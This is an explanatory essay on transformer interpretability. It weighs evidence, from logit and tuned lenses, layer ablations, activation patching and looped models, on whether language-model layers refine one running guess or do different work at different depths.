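# Do language models refine concepts layer by layer? The causal and statistical evidence

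## What a story about concepts refining across layers claims

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a series of layers. Interpretability researchers study what those layers compute, and they often describe their findings as a story in which a vague idea appears in the early layers, the middle layers sharpen it, and the last layers turn it into the answer. Researchers disagree about whether such stories describe what the network does or whether people fit them to it afterwards. The question is hard to settle partly because each story combines several claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

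### Tokens, layers and the running sum

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits into four. Each token then gets a vector, a long list of numbers, which each layer changes in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, never from later ones, and a small feed-forward network then processes the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector.

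The vector at any depth is therefore a running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_k$ is what attention added in layer $k$, and $m_k$ is what the feed-forward network added. After the last layer a fixed matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. To write a whole sentence, the model appends one token to the text and runs again.

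People commonly picture the running sum either as a draft of the output that each layer adds to or as a communication channel, the view Elhage and colleagues favour. In the second picture, layer 5 can write information that layer 40 reads and the layers in between ignore. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. A blog post, *gears level mental models of transformer interpretability*, points out that the two pictures are compatible, because deeper layers can read a half-finished draft of the output. The architecture therefore allows a model to improve a single answer gradually or to pass separate results between layers, and examining the architecture alone can't show which of these a trained model does.

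### Reading the stream and interfering with it

Broadly, researchers can study the stream either by reading it without changing the model or by changing something and observing the output.

A *readout* translates the vector at some layer into something a person can understand, usually a ranked list of words. The simplest readout, the logit lens, applies the unembedding to that vector as if that layer were the last.

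An *ablation* removes a component or one direction in the stream, often by setting it to zero or its average value. If the model then does worse at a task, the removed part mattered for that task, at least on the tested prompts.

An *activation patch* takes three runs. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, the model first runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and then on "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but with the vector at one layer and position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that vector carried enough information to change it.

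A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to rewrite the model's vectors as sums of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. People or other language models then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and guess a label for it, such as "country-related terms".

A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components and connections that is supposed to carry out a particular task. It is rarely the whole mechanism. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of a behaviour's variance.

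### An invented example and its four claims

As an invented example, suppose a 40-layer model is given the prompt "The capital of the country that makes champagne is", and a readout at the last token shows "drink" at layer 8, "France" at layer 22 and "Paris" at layer 36. The natural story is that the model starts with a rough idea of the topic, narrows it down to a country, and ends at the city.

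That story contains four claims:

1. Each concept can be read out at the layer in question.
2. The readouts follow a real order, with "drink" before "France" and "France" before "Paris".
3. The later concept developed from the earlier one. This is the lineage claim.
4. Later layers use what the readout shows.

Readability is the easiest to establish, since a readout either produces the word or doesn't. But a miss is only weak evidence that the concept is absent. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) tested questions of the champagne type on two models that handle both text and images. It started with sixteen questions, such as one asking on which continent the biggest land animal lives, and kept those that a model answered correctly without ever naming the intermediate animal or object. At the last word of the description, three text readouts ranked the unnamed object among their ten most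 likely words in at most four questions per model. The study's own method, which renders the model's internal state as a picture, did better, and it did best at formatting tokens that come after the question and carry almost no meaning. It is therefore optimistic to expect a clean sequence like "drink", "France", "Paris" at one position. The intermediate concept may be somewhere else in the text, or in a form that the readout can't translate.

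To show the order in which concepts appear, a readout method has to work about equally well at every depth. If it barely works before layer 20, "France" will seem to appear at around layer 20 even if it was in the stream from layer 10. Barez and colleagues report that one recent readout, the Jacobian lens, gives noise in early layers and little beyond the model's own output in the last ones. Showing only the top word adds another distortion. In a real readout that Lincroft and colleagues display, the layer-20 vector at the word "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower prompt has "France" in first place and "Paris" in third. A chart of only the top words would show "France" giving way to "Paris" some layers later, even if only their ranking had changed.

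The order should also hold on many prompts. Nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), which introduced the logit lens, describes a general trend across layers from nonsense to shallow guesses to better guesses, but notes that some of these phases are sometimes missing.

The lineage claim is the hardest of the four, and the one people most often take for granted. Attention gives every layer access to the position of the word "champagne". Layer 8 could write "drink" because champagne is a drink, and layer 22 could independently write "France" because champagne comes from France. The readouts would look the same as if one had grown out of the other. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to remove "drink" at layer 8 and check whether "France" weakens at layer 22 by more than it does after removing an unrelated direction of similar size. It may well not, because knowing that champagne is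 a drink doesn't help much in finding out where it comes from.

Showing that later layers use a concept also requires an intervention. Barez and colleagues warn that a vector can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a readout will detect these as readily as anything else. A direct test would swap "France" for "Italy" in the middle layers and check whether the model answers "Rome". If it does, later layers use the country, which is good support for the link from "France" to "Paris" but not for the link from "drink" to "France". If the answer stays "Paris", the result is harder to interpret, because the model may also hold the same information somewhere the swap missed.

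### Refining a guess and computing in steps

The champagne story would have a further problem even if all four claims were true. "France" is the answer to a different question, which the model has to compute before it can reach "Paris", rather than a less precise version of "Paris". A guess that became more precise would look more like "some city", then "a European capital", then "Paris".

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, drew this distinction for image networks that add their layers' outputs to a running sum, as transformers do. In one kind of network each layer computes a new representation. In the other, a group of layers shares one target, the first of them makes a rough estimate, and the rest improve it. Greff and colleagues say that such a group preserves "feature identity", and they define this as

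$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

where $a_i^k$ is the value of feature $i$ after layer $k$, and $A_i$ is the value toward which that feature is converging. On average over the data, in other words, every layer's estimate is already right, and what shrinks with depth is the scatter around it.

They checked this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer network whose layers fall into four groups. The average error was close to zero in three of the groups, but the estimates in the last group were too low on average. Within each group, the scatter fell from layer to layer. Refinement predicts an average error near zero and falling scatter, but a random walk would also produce both if the target is the group's own final output, because its steps average to zero and it gets closer to its endpoint as fewer steps remain.

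Removing layers separates the two kinds of network better. If every layer builds something new out of the layer before, removing one should ruin the output of every later layer. Greff and colleagues cite an experiment in which this happened to an older, 15-layer image network without a running sum. With any one layer removed, it got about 90 percent of its answers wrong on a task with ten categories, the same as random guessing. Networks with a running sum lost only a little accuracy.

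If a model computes in steps, it has to solve sub-problems and then combine the solutions. A transformer has no loops within a single run, so each layer can only build on what earlier layers have finished. Problems with more steps should therefore occupy more layers, and the later steps of a problem should happen in later layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) set out both predictions in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* and found no evidence of either in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, although the results were less clear for two-step questions than for arithmetic. In the second half of the layers, they mostly saw adjustments to next-token probabilities.

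In the champagne example, a successful swap of "France" for "Italy" would be evidence that the model computes in steps, but it would not show that the model refines a concept. A readout in which the probability of "Paris" climbs smoothly over the last ten layers is consistent with refinement but doesn't show whether the model ever worked out the country. One network can both compute in steps and refine concepts, at different depths or even at the same depth for different parts of a problem.

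### What "just-so story" means here

The phrase "just-so story" comes from Rudyard Kipling's children's tales about how animals got their features, such as how the leopard got its spots. As a criticism, it means that someone built an explanation to fit facts already known and that no evidence could count against it. Naomi Saphra (2023), in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, criticized explanations of neural networks on these grounds. She argues that researchers find a tidy pattern in a finished model and assign it a purpose, when the pattern might be a side effect of training or a leftover from an early phase that the model no longer uses. She recommends checking how the pattern develops during training, and grants that causal claims also need interventions.

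Layer stories are open to the charge because opposite versions both sound reasonable once the data are in, and a reader who would have accepted either learns little from hearing one. The champagne story runs from the general to the specific. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), which labelled the features active at each layer while a model worked on questions, reports roughly the opposite direction, with topic-specific concepts in the early layers and concepts that are more abstract or related to judging candidate answers in the later ones.

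Automation can make this worse. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) includes machine-written summaries of what each group of layers does and an automatic check of every claim. The check marked one claim, that the early layers encode the basic elements of the input, as "Verified", and gave as evidence that this is "a well-established general principle". A check that accepts a general principle as evidence will pass the standard story for almost any model.

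A layer story can still be true, but until it is tested it is a hypothesis. It is more than a just-so story once it makes predictions that could fail. The champagne story predicts that "Mexico" should appear in the middle layers if the prompt says "tequila", and that removing "France" should lower the probability of "Paris" more than that of an answer that doesn't depend on the country.

There are three competing views of such stories. The first is that each layer improves a running guess, so the readouts are successive drafts of one answer. The second is that different depths do different work. For instance, *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) describes a transformer, trained on artificial data, that holds its most abstract information in the middle layers and uses the latter half of the stack to refine the prediction.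 The third is a suspicion that the method itself produces the stories, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports by pointing to plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights. All three views are compatible with "France" showing up at layer 22, but they differ on whether it is an early draft of "Paris", a separate result that later layers need, or a word that the readout would have produced anyway.

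## The view that each layer improves a running guess

If "France" at layer 22 is an early guess at "Paris", then all layers do roughly the same thing, which is to make the current guess a little better. This idea predates the transformer and comes from attempts to explain why residual networks, image classifiers that keep a running sum, still work almost as well after losing a layer. Greff and colleagues also cite an experiment in which another group shuffled the layers of a trained 110-layer network, moving them only within groups of layers whose vectors have the same size. The error rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling, and many of the new orders did hardly any harm. This is easy to explain if layers 29 and 30 both make small corrections to the same estimate, but hard to explain if layer 30 depends on the particular output of layer 29.

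### Measuring whether a layer helps

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) made this idea measurable in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*. Their hypothesis, called iterative inference, is that each layer moves the running sum in a direction that lowers the loss, the error that training is meant to minimize. For a language model, the loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

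Let $L(h)$ be the loss if the vector $h$ went straight to the output and skipped the remaining layers. The next layer adds an update $F(h)$. If the update is small, then

$$L(h + F(h)) \approx L(h) + F(h)\cdot\nabla L(h)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(h)$ lists how fast the loss rises as each number in $h$ rises. The dot product multiplies each number in the update by the matching number in the gradient and adds the products. If the total is negative, the layer has improved the guess.

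Suppose that $h$ has only two numbers, a score for "Paris" and a score for "Rome", and that "Paris" is correct. With $h = (1, 1)$, both words get 50 percent and the loss is 0.693. The gradient is $(-0.5, 0.5)$, since raising the "Paris" score lowers the loss and raising the "Rome" score increases it. If a layer adds $(0.4, 0.2)$ to $h$, the dot product of this update with the gradient is $0.4 \times (-0.5) + 0.2 \times 0.5 = -0.1$, so the formula predicts a loss of 0.593. The exact loss is 0.598, with "Paris" at 55 percent. The loss fell even though both scores rose, because the layer raised the "Paris" score more.

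A layer that added $(3, 3)$ would write far more into the stream without changing the prediction. For a layer that added $(4, 0)$, the approximation gives a loss of about −1.3, which is impossible because the loss can't be negative. The true value is 0.018. So the argument only works for small updates.

Applying the formula to one layer after another gives

$$L(h_L) \approx L(h_0) + \sum_{k=1}^{L} F_k \cdot \nabla L(h_{k-1})$$

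where $F_k$ is everything that layer $k$ adds. Training lowers the left-hand side, so it pushes the sum on the right down. Strictly speaking, the pressure is on the total. One layer could make the guess worse if later layers more than made up for it, so it takes a measurement to find out whether every layer helps.

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between update and gradient, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors and runs from −1 to 1. The cosine was negative at every layer in four kinds of residual network, and more negative in the upper layers. But in two of the four, the first few layers changed the vector drastically, by up to twice its length, and removing the first layer was catastrophic. Most of the upper layers made small changes, and the network could do without any one of them. So Jastrzębski and colleagues, who defined iterative inference,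 already confined it mainly to the upper part of the network.

They also tried reusing layers, which should work if the layers do similar things. Running the last layer of a trained 110-layer network 20 extra times, with its output scaled down, raised accuracy on borderline test images from 43 to 53 percent. This is weak evidence, because there were only about 51 such images and the overall test loss got worse. Training a network with shared upper layers gave more convincing evidence, although it failed until they gave each repetition its own normalization. The shared network then had an error rate of 6.62 percent with a third of the parameters, compared with 6.13 percent for the full network and 6.99 percent for an ordinary network about the same size as the shared one.

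### The logit lens

The quantity $L(h)$ already assumes that the remaining layers do nothing. The logit lens makes the same assumption and displays the words. A language model with $L$ layers computes its scores, or logits, as

$$\text{logits} = \text{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Big)\,W_U$$

where Norm rescales the vector and $W_U$ is the unembedding. The logit lens drops the sum:

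$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

The lens's output at layer $\ell$ is exactly what the model would output if someone switched off every later layer, so in a sense the lens ablates the rest of the network.

In the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the middle layers gave sensible guesses under this lens. This was not guaranteed. *interpreting GPT* points out that a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and compute the same outputs, yet give nonsense under the lens. After "GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the lens first gave "million", but the final layers settled on a comma. The right answer was "billion", so the guess converged on the model's own output, which was wrong here. At most positions, the model's final top word already ranked near the top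 by the middle layers.

The post suggests that the change is gradual because training usually penalizes the squares of the weights, which favors small steps. If the penalty is 1 when a single layer makes a change of size 1, the total penalty for ten layers that each contribute 0.1 is only $10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$. The running sum also makes it easy to keep using the same format.

One of the post's examples fits this view less well. When a prompt repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word stayed low in the ranking until the last few layers. Later layers seem to have copied the word from earlier in the text rather than improved a rough answer already in the stream at that position.

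### The tuned lens

Zero is an odd stand-in for what the later layers would have added. If they add roughly the same vector to every input, leaving it out makes the reading worse for no interesting reason. The format of the stream also drifts with depth, and on some models the logit lens gives little that makes sense. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, addressed both problems with a small trained correction for each layer:

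$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average of what is missing, and the matrix $A_\ell$ translates from the layer's format into that of the last layer. Training leaves the model itself alone and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, so as to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}\right]$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability that the full model gives to token $v$ and $q_\ell(v)$ is the lens's probability. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two agree. The target is the model's own output, which gives the lens no incentive to learn facts about language that the model missed.

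The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia models, a family of open models built for research, and its error fell fairly smoothly from layer to layer. This is weak evidence of refinement, because the error would also fall in an image network that detects edges, then curves, then faces. It is easier to name the object in a picture from faces than from edges, even though a face is not a refined version of an edge.

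A better test is whether one layer's lens works on another layer, because a running guess should stay in much the same format. In Pythia 12B it usually did, with a modest loss of accuracy between nearby layers and a larger one as the statistics of their vectors diverged. If this had failed, I would doubt that the layers refine a guess. But we should expect some success whatever the layers are doing, because neighbouring layers share most of the running sum, so a lens that works on one should nearly work on the next.

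Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens uses the same information as the model. They searched for the directions in the stream whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed those directions from the model itself. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions ranked closely by their effects on the lens and on the model, with a correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but almost none on the model. In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the ten most important directions at a layer with values from a different text. The lens's prediction and the model's output moved in more similar directions at later layers than at early ones, and the tuned lens did somewhat better than the logit lens throughout. These results make it unlikely that the lens uses only information that the model ignores. However, each test examined one layer at a time, so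 the results don't trace a guess from one layer to the next.

A running guess can also get less accurate. When the prompt contained examples with wrong answers, intermediate layers of several models gave better answers under the tuned lens than the last layer did. In three of the models, accuracy peaked a little before the halfway layer and then fell to chance. The later layers were still bringing the prediction closer to the model's output, which followed the wrong examples.

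### The gradient test on a language model

The most direct evidence for iterative inference in a transformer is in an appendix to the same paper, where Belrose and colleagues repeated the cosine measurement on the 32-layer Pythia 6.9B, using about 16 million tokens of text. At every layer, the update pointed against the loss gradient at least 95 percent of the time.

The cosines were tiny, at most 0.05 in absolute value, but nearly all were below −0.0006. Among random vectors with the same number of entries (8.4 million, one for each number in the stream at each position of a text), only 5 percent of cosines were that low. Random vectors are a lenient comparison, because real activations vary mostly along a few directions and so line up by accident more often. But accidental alignments would be positive about as often as negative, and the model's cosines were almost always negative.

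The small cosine means that little of each update points in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The square of the cosine gives the share of an update's squared length that lies along the gradient, which is at most 0.25 percent here. The rest has no first-order effect on the loss. It could be noise or material that other layers or positions will use later, like the $(3, 3)$ update in the two-number example, which was large but did not change the prediction.

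Belrose and colleagues also deleted the 32 layers one at a time. Only the first was crucial, and removing any other barely raised the error. This fits the refinement view, as the same result did in the image networks.

### How feed-forward layers raise words

The gradient test shows that updates help without showing what they contain. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, took the updates apart. The output of a feed-forward network is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, $\sum_i m_i v_i$, in which only the weights $m_i$ depend on the input. Adding one of these terms to a vector $x$ changes the probability of a word $w$ according to

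$$p(w) \propto \exp(e_w\cdot x)\,\exp(m_i\, e_w\cdot v_i)$$

where $e_w$ is the word's row in the unembedding. Each term therefore multiplies the odds of certain words and leaves a record of which words those are.

Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns in the 30 words whose scores each vector raises most. One vector in GPT-2 raised "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, 55 percent of the top words belonged to some recognizable pattern, against 23 percent for random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37 and 16 percent. People evidently find patterns in random lists too, but more of the words fit a pattern when they came from the models' vectors.

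The layers mostly worked by raising words' scores. In a larger GPT-2, when a word rose to first place and stayed there, at least one of the ten biggest terms in that layer usually raised its score strongly. When a word lost first place, the average effect on its score was close to zero, so other words had overtaken it. The last few layers, however, lowered the leading word's score as well as raising it. Geva and colleagues also switched on ten vectors that raise the scores of words such as "safe" and "thank". This reduced the share of toxic continuations from 58.5 to 30.8 percent, but made the model moderately worse at predicting text.

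Many layers adjust the odds of recognizable groups of words, which makes the running guess much more concrete but also makes it look less like a single concept being refined. The "coffee" vector raises the odds of the same words every time it is active. The groups being adjusted change from layer to layer, and several broad adjustments that overlap on one word can produce a precise answer.

### From GPT-2 to looped models

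These studies all predate 2025 and used models that are small by current standards. In newer models, Csordás, Manning and Potts saw adjustments to next-token probabilities that fit the view, at least for the second half of the layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) still uses the logit lens rather than the tuned lens, because the study aims to measure how close the stream already is to a readable answer, while the tuned lens estimates what the stream would become after further processing.

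The most informative new evidence comes from looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times. If a model repeats one operation, that operation would need to be something like improving the current answer, so looped models are the most favourable case for this view.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied two looped transformers. Ouro runs a stack of 48 layers four times, and its training computes a loss at the end of every loop, so the logit lens works well at those points. Its output after the third loop matched its final output for 92 percent of tokens. Harder prompts took more loops. For the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" ranked first after one loop. For the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", a readout in the middle of the first loop gave "boots", "footwear" and "shoe", and one in the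 second loop gave "Italy". For 47 + 38, "eighty" appeared at the end of the second loop, but the answer didn't settle until the fourth.

The sum is a clear example of a guess that sharpens, although the spelled-out answer also begins with "eighty". The boot example differs because "Italy" is an intermediate result, not a more precise version of "boot". Both kinds of progress appear as convergence over loops.

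Wang and Reid then tested whether "Italy" in the third loop is carried forward from the second. They used the Jacobian lens, which here estimates how a vector at one depth affects a later depth on average. Within a loop, "Italy" was carried forward. Between loops, what carried over was only about a tenth of the usual strength of "Italy" in the next loop, no better than for control words. They infer that each Ouro loop passes on a running guess in a form close to output words, and that the next loop works out the concept again from that guess. An averaged, linear map could miss a concept that crosses in another form, but their interventions are consistent with the inference. An edit had to be repeated in every remaining loop because each loop tended to restore the original content.

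The other model, Huginn, repeats a core of only four layers, 16 times in this study, and feeds the encoded prompt back in at every repetition. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable from the second or third repetition to the last. To test whether the model had found its answer early and held on to it, Wang and Reid replaced the encoded prompt partway through with one that differed by a word. The final answer switched to that of the new prompt in all 30 runs, even when the swap came at the twelfth repetition, and the old answer faded within about two repetitions. When they instead cut off the encoded prompt at the eighth repetition, the median rank of the answer went from 11 to 2,749 in a single step, and soon to the level of chance. Huginn therefore keeps recomputing its answer from the prompt, and "Tokyo" stayed readable because the model kept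 receiving the same prompt.

An earlier study of Huginn, *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), found little smooth refinement. It tracked the rank of the final answer on 100 arithmetic questions, and the rank swung up and down within every repetition, depending on which of the four layers was read and with which lens. The study then followed a single layer on 67 short problems that the model got right, such as 2 × 3 + 1. If the model computed in steps, the intermediate result, 6, should appear before the answer, 7. Both rose quickly and together, with the final answer generally ahead except for a brief, unexplained reversal around the sixth repetition. This is evidence against step-by-step computation, at least in a form these lenses can detect. The swings in the first test also don't look like a guess that gets a little better at each layer.

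Part of the explanation may be that the layers inside a loop do different things. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for up to 128 loops. In three of them, including Huginn, the stream settled into a cycle, converging at each layer to a fixed vector that differed from layer to layer. In the fourth, Ouro, it kept drifting. In most of the models, the layers within a loop went through stages much like those of an ordinary transformer. If so, refinement, where it occurs, happens across whole loops and is little evidence of what one layer does for the next.

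A loss at every loop doesn't force a model to refine its guess either, because the model can achieve most of the reduction in loss by making nearly its final guess in the first loop. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, trained small looped models this way and found that some hardly changed their predictions after the first loop. These models rescaled the vector before every readout but not between loops, so the immediate loss didn't penalize growth in the vector's length. The length reached tens of thousands, and further updates could barely change the vector's direction. When a penalty on length was added, the models' predictions again improved with each loop.

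### What a falling loss leaves open

The gradient result has a similar weakness. A trained network predicts better than its unprocessed input vector would, so the loss has to fall somewhere between the first layer and the last, and training favours any layer that contributes. The measurement on Pythia also shows that the contributions are spread over all 32 layers, but it doesn't show that one concept persists through those layers and becomes more exact.

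Successive layers can improve a guess without using each other's output. In a toy model, four possible answers, "Paris", "Rome", "Provence" and "Tuscany", each start at 25 percent. One layer responds to "capital" in the prompt and adds 2 to the scores of both cities. The next responds to "champagne" and adds 2 to the scores of both French places. The probability of "Paris" rises from 25 to 44 to 78 percent. Both updates point against the loss gradient, and a readout would show "some city" narrowing down to "Paris". But the second layer does not use the first layer's output, so it would add the same amounts if the first were deleted. If the two layers were swapped, the probabilities of "Paris" would be the same at each step, but the readout would show "somewhere in France" narrowing down to "Paris".

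## The view that different depths do different work

The two layers of the toy model could be swapped without changing the answer. Researchers who think that different depths do different work expect such a swap to change the answer in a real model, at least when the layers are far apart. An early layer may have to combine the four tokens of "Colosseum" before a later layer can retrieve the building's location. On this view, "refinement" describes at most the last part of the network, after earlier layers have computed most of what the answer requires.

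### Four proposed stages

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) skipped one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, then measured how often each model's top choice for the next token stayed the same. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top choices overall, but the damage depended on which layers were changed. Skipping or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two was catastrophic in some. In the middle layers, swapping two neighbours did less harm than skipping one.

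The refinement view predicts that the middle layers will be robust, but their robustness could have other explanations, such as later layers compensating for the missing one. The fragility of the layers at either end fits the division of labour better. However, Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the step that gives each token its starting vector, so we can't infer much from its importance about how the other layers share the work. Swapping neighbouring layers is also a weak test, because if a stage lasts ten layers, most neighbours belong to the same stage. The experiment can't show whether layer 5 could do the job of layer 25.

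The case for stages therefore rests mostly on other measurements, from which Lad and colleagues propose this sequence:

| Stage | Approximate position | Proposed work |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Build features of meaning, such as which sense of "bank" applies |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn those features into candidate next tokens |
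| Residual sharpening | Last tenth or so | Lower the scores of unlikely candidates and adjust confidence |

Attention goes mostly to the nearest tokens in the early layers and spreads out with depth. In Pythia 2.8B, one part of the attention in layer 2 moves information from the earlier tokens of a long word to its last token.

For the second stage, Lad and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a layer's vectors. These probes classified whether a word like "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where the logit lens still spread its probability over many tokens. The middle layers apparently contain information about meaning that hasn't yet become a prediction of the next token. This is a problem for the simplest version of the refinement view, in which the only progress between layers is a better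 prediction. Its defenders can reply that the logit lens decodes the middle layers poorly, since the error of the tuned lens on Pythia falls fairly smoothly from the start.

Around the midpoint, the feed-forward networks begin to contain many neurons that raise the scores of specific tokens. These neurons are most common at about 85 percent of the depth, after which they are outnumbered by neurons that lower the scores of specific tokens. Lad and colleagues also ran each layer in a block of five twice. Doing this in the second half of the network made the predictions more confident, and doing it at 80 to 90 percent of the depth also improved scores on standard tests. This supports refinement in the late layers, because a layer that can do more of the same job when it runs again is probably adjusting an existing prediction.

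It is less clear whether the final adjustment sharpens the prediction. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* found that in almost all the models it tested, which came from several families, the last few layers spread the probabilities out again after earlier layers had concentrated them. In the abstract of the conference version of their paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), Lad and colleagues rename the fourth stage "residual calibration", which fits that finding better. They also call the four stages a hypothesis, having called them a framework in the earlier abstract. They acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow other paths. The four stages therefore summarize average trends, and it is hard to say what result on a single prompt would contradict them.

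### The break near the middle

Csordás and colleagues looked for a boundary by testing which layers depend on which. They ran a prompt through Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and recorded what each layer added to the stream. Then they ran the prompt again with layer $s$ skipped and calculated, for every later layer $\ell$,

$$\frac{\lVert F_\ell - \bar{F}_\ell \rVert}{\lVert F_\ell \rVert}$$

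where $F_\ell$ is what the layer normally adds, $\bar{F}_\ell$ is what it adds after the skip, and the double bars stand for length. If a layer normally adds $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, and adds $(3, 3)$ after the skip, the score is $1/5 = 0.2$. They kept the highest score over all tokens and prompts, because a late layer might need a particular earlier one only occasionally.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed a lot of what the later layers did. Skipping one in the second half changed much less, but affected the model's output about as much. So the late layers matter but mostly don't build on each other, much like the layers of the toy model.

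In a second experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only up to some point in the text and measured the effect only on the tokens after that point. The second half of the network had hardly any influence on those tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. So if the model computes a number at one token and uses it ten tokens later, the number has to come mostly from the first half. The influence dropped abruptly with about 40 layers left. Some decline with depth is unavoidable, since a later token can use what layer 70 wrote only in the ten remaining layers, but this would produce a gradual decline.

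Other measurements changed at about the same depth. Each layer's addition became smaller relative to the residual stream. The additions also went from pointing partly against the stream, which suggests erasing, to pointing partly along it, which suggests strengthening. The logit lens predictions began to match the model's final output. The drop in relative size is the least informative of these changes, because the stream vector gets longer with depth, so even an addition of constant size would shrink relative to it.

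These main results rest on 10 randomly chosen problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. They are still useful evidence, because the late layers showed little influence even though taking the maximum exaggerates it. But the purpose of taking the maximum was to catch rare cases in which late layers do build on each other, and ten problems of one type could easily miss them.

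The smaller and larger Llama 3.1 models showed the same pattern, and most of the Qwen 3 models showed a weaker form of it. Qwen 3 32B was an exception, as its early layers hardly built on each other's results from earlier tokens. Most of the exchange between tokens began around layer 40, and a single layer did much of it. Different depths still seem to do different work in that model, but the division differs from Llama's.

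Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried to locate the break in twelve models based on Qwen 2.5. They used three definitions:

- the layer at which additions to the stream start to point along it
- the layer at which the logit lens's divergence from the final output drops below half its maximum
- the layer at which more than 30 percent of the lens's top five tokens match the final top five

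For Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, these three definitions place the break on GSM8K at layers 46, 57 and 59. For one of the smallest models, the half-maximum rule placed it at layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on problems from a high-school maths contest. Hu and colleagues warn that their measures are somewhat unstable. If there were a clean boundary between two kinds of work, all three definitions should place it at about the same depth. Either the change is gradual in these models, or the definitions measure different things.

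Csordás and colleagues also compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's vector from the smaller model's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as the halfway points of the two models. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more and smaller steps. This fits the idea of stages that stretch with the size of the network. But a steadily improving guess would also be about half finished halfway through both models, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two views. It also comes from a single pair of models.

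### Whether harder problems use more layers

To test whether problems with more steps occupy more layers, Csordás and colleagues defined a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

where $e_\ell$ is the effect of skipping layer $\ell$ on later tokens. The score is the average layer number, weighted by importance. In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, it is 2.0, and if all four layers mattered equally, it would be 2.5. Csordás and colleagues calculated it for maths problems at different levels of difficulty and for questions that require different numbers of facts, with 20 examples per level. The score didn't rise with either.

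They also replaced the vector at one token with an uninformative average to find out how far into the network the model still needed that token. In an arithmetic problem, all the numbers remained important until about the middle of the network. A model that worked through the steps in order would stop needing the first numbers at an earlier layer than the last ones.

Hu and colleagues also found no clear difference in how much of their depth models used for contest problems and for simple sentence completion. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning did not use more of their depth than the models they came from. Such training presumably helps because the model can write down intermediate results and read them again, with another pass through the layers for each token.

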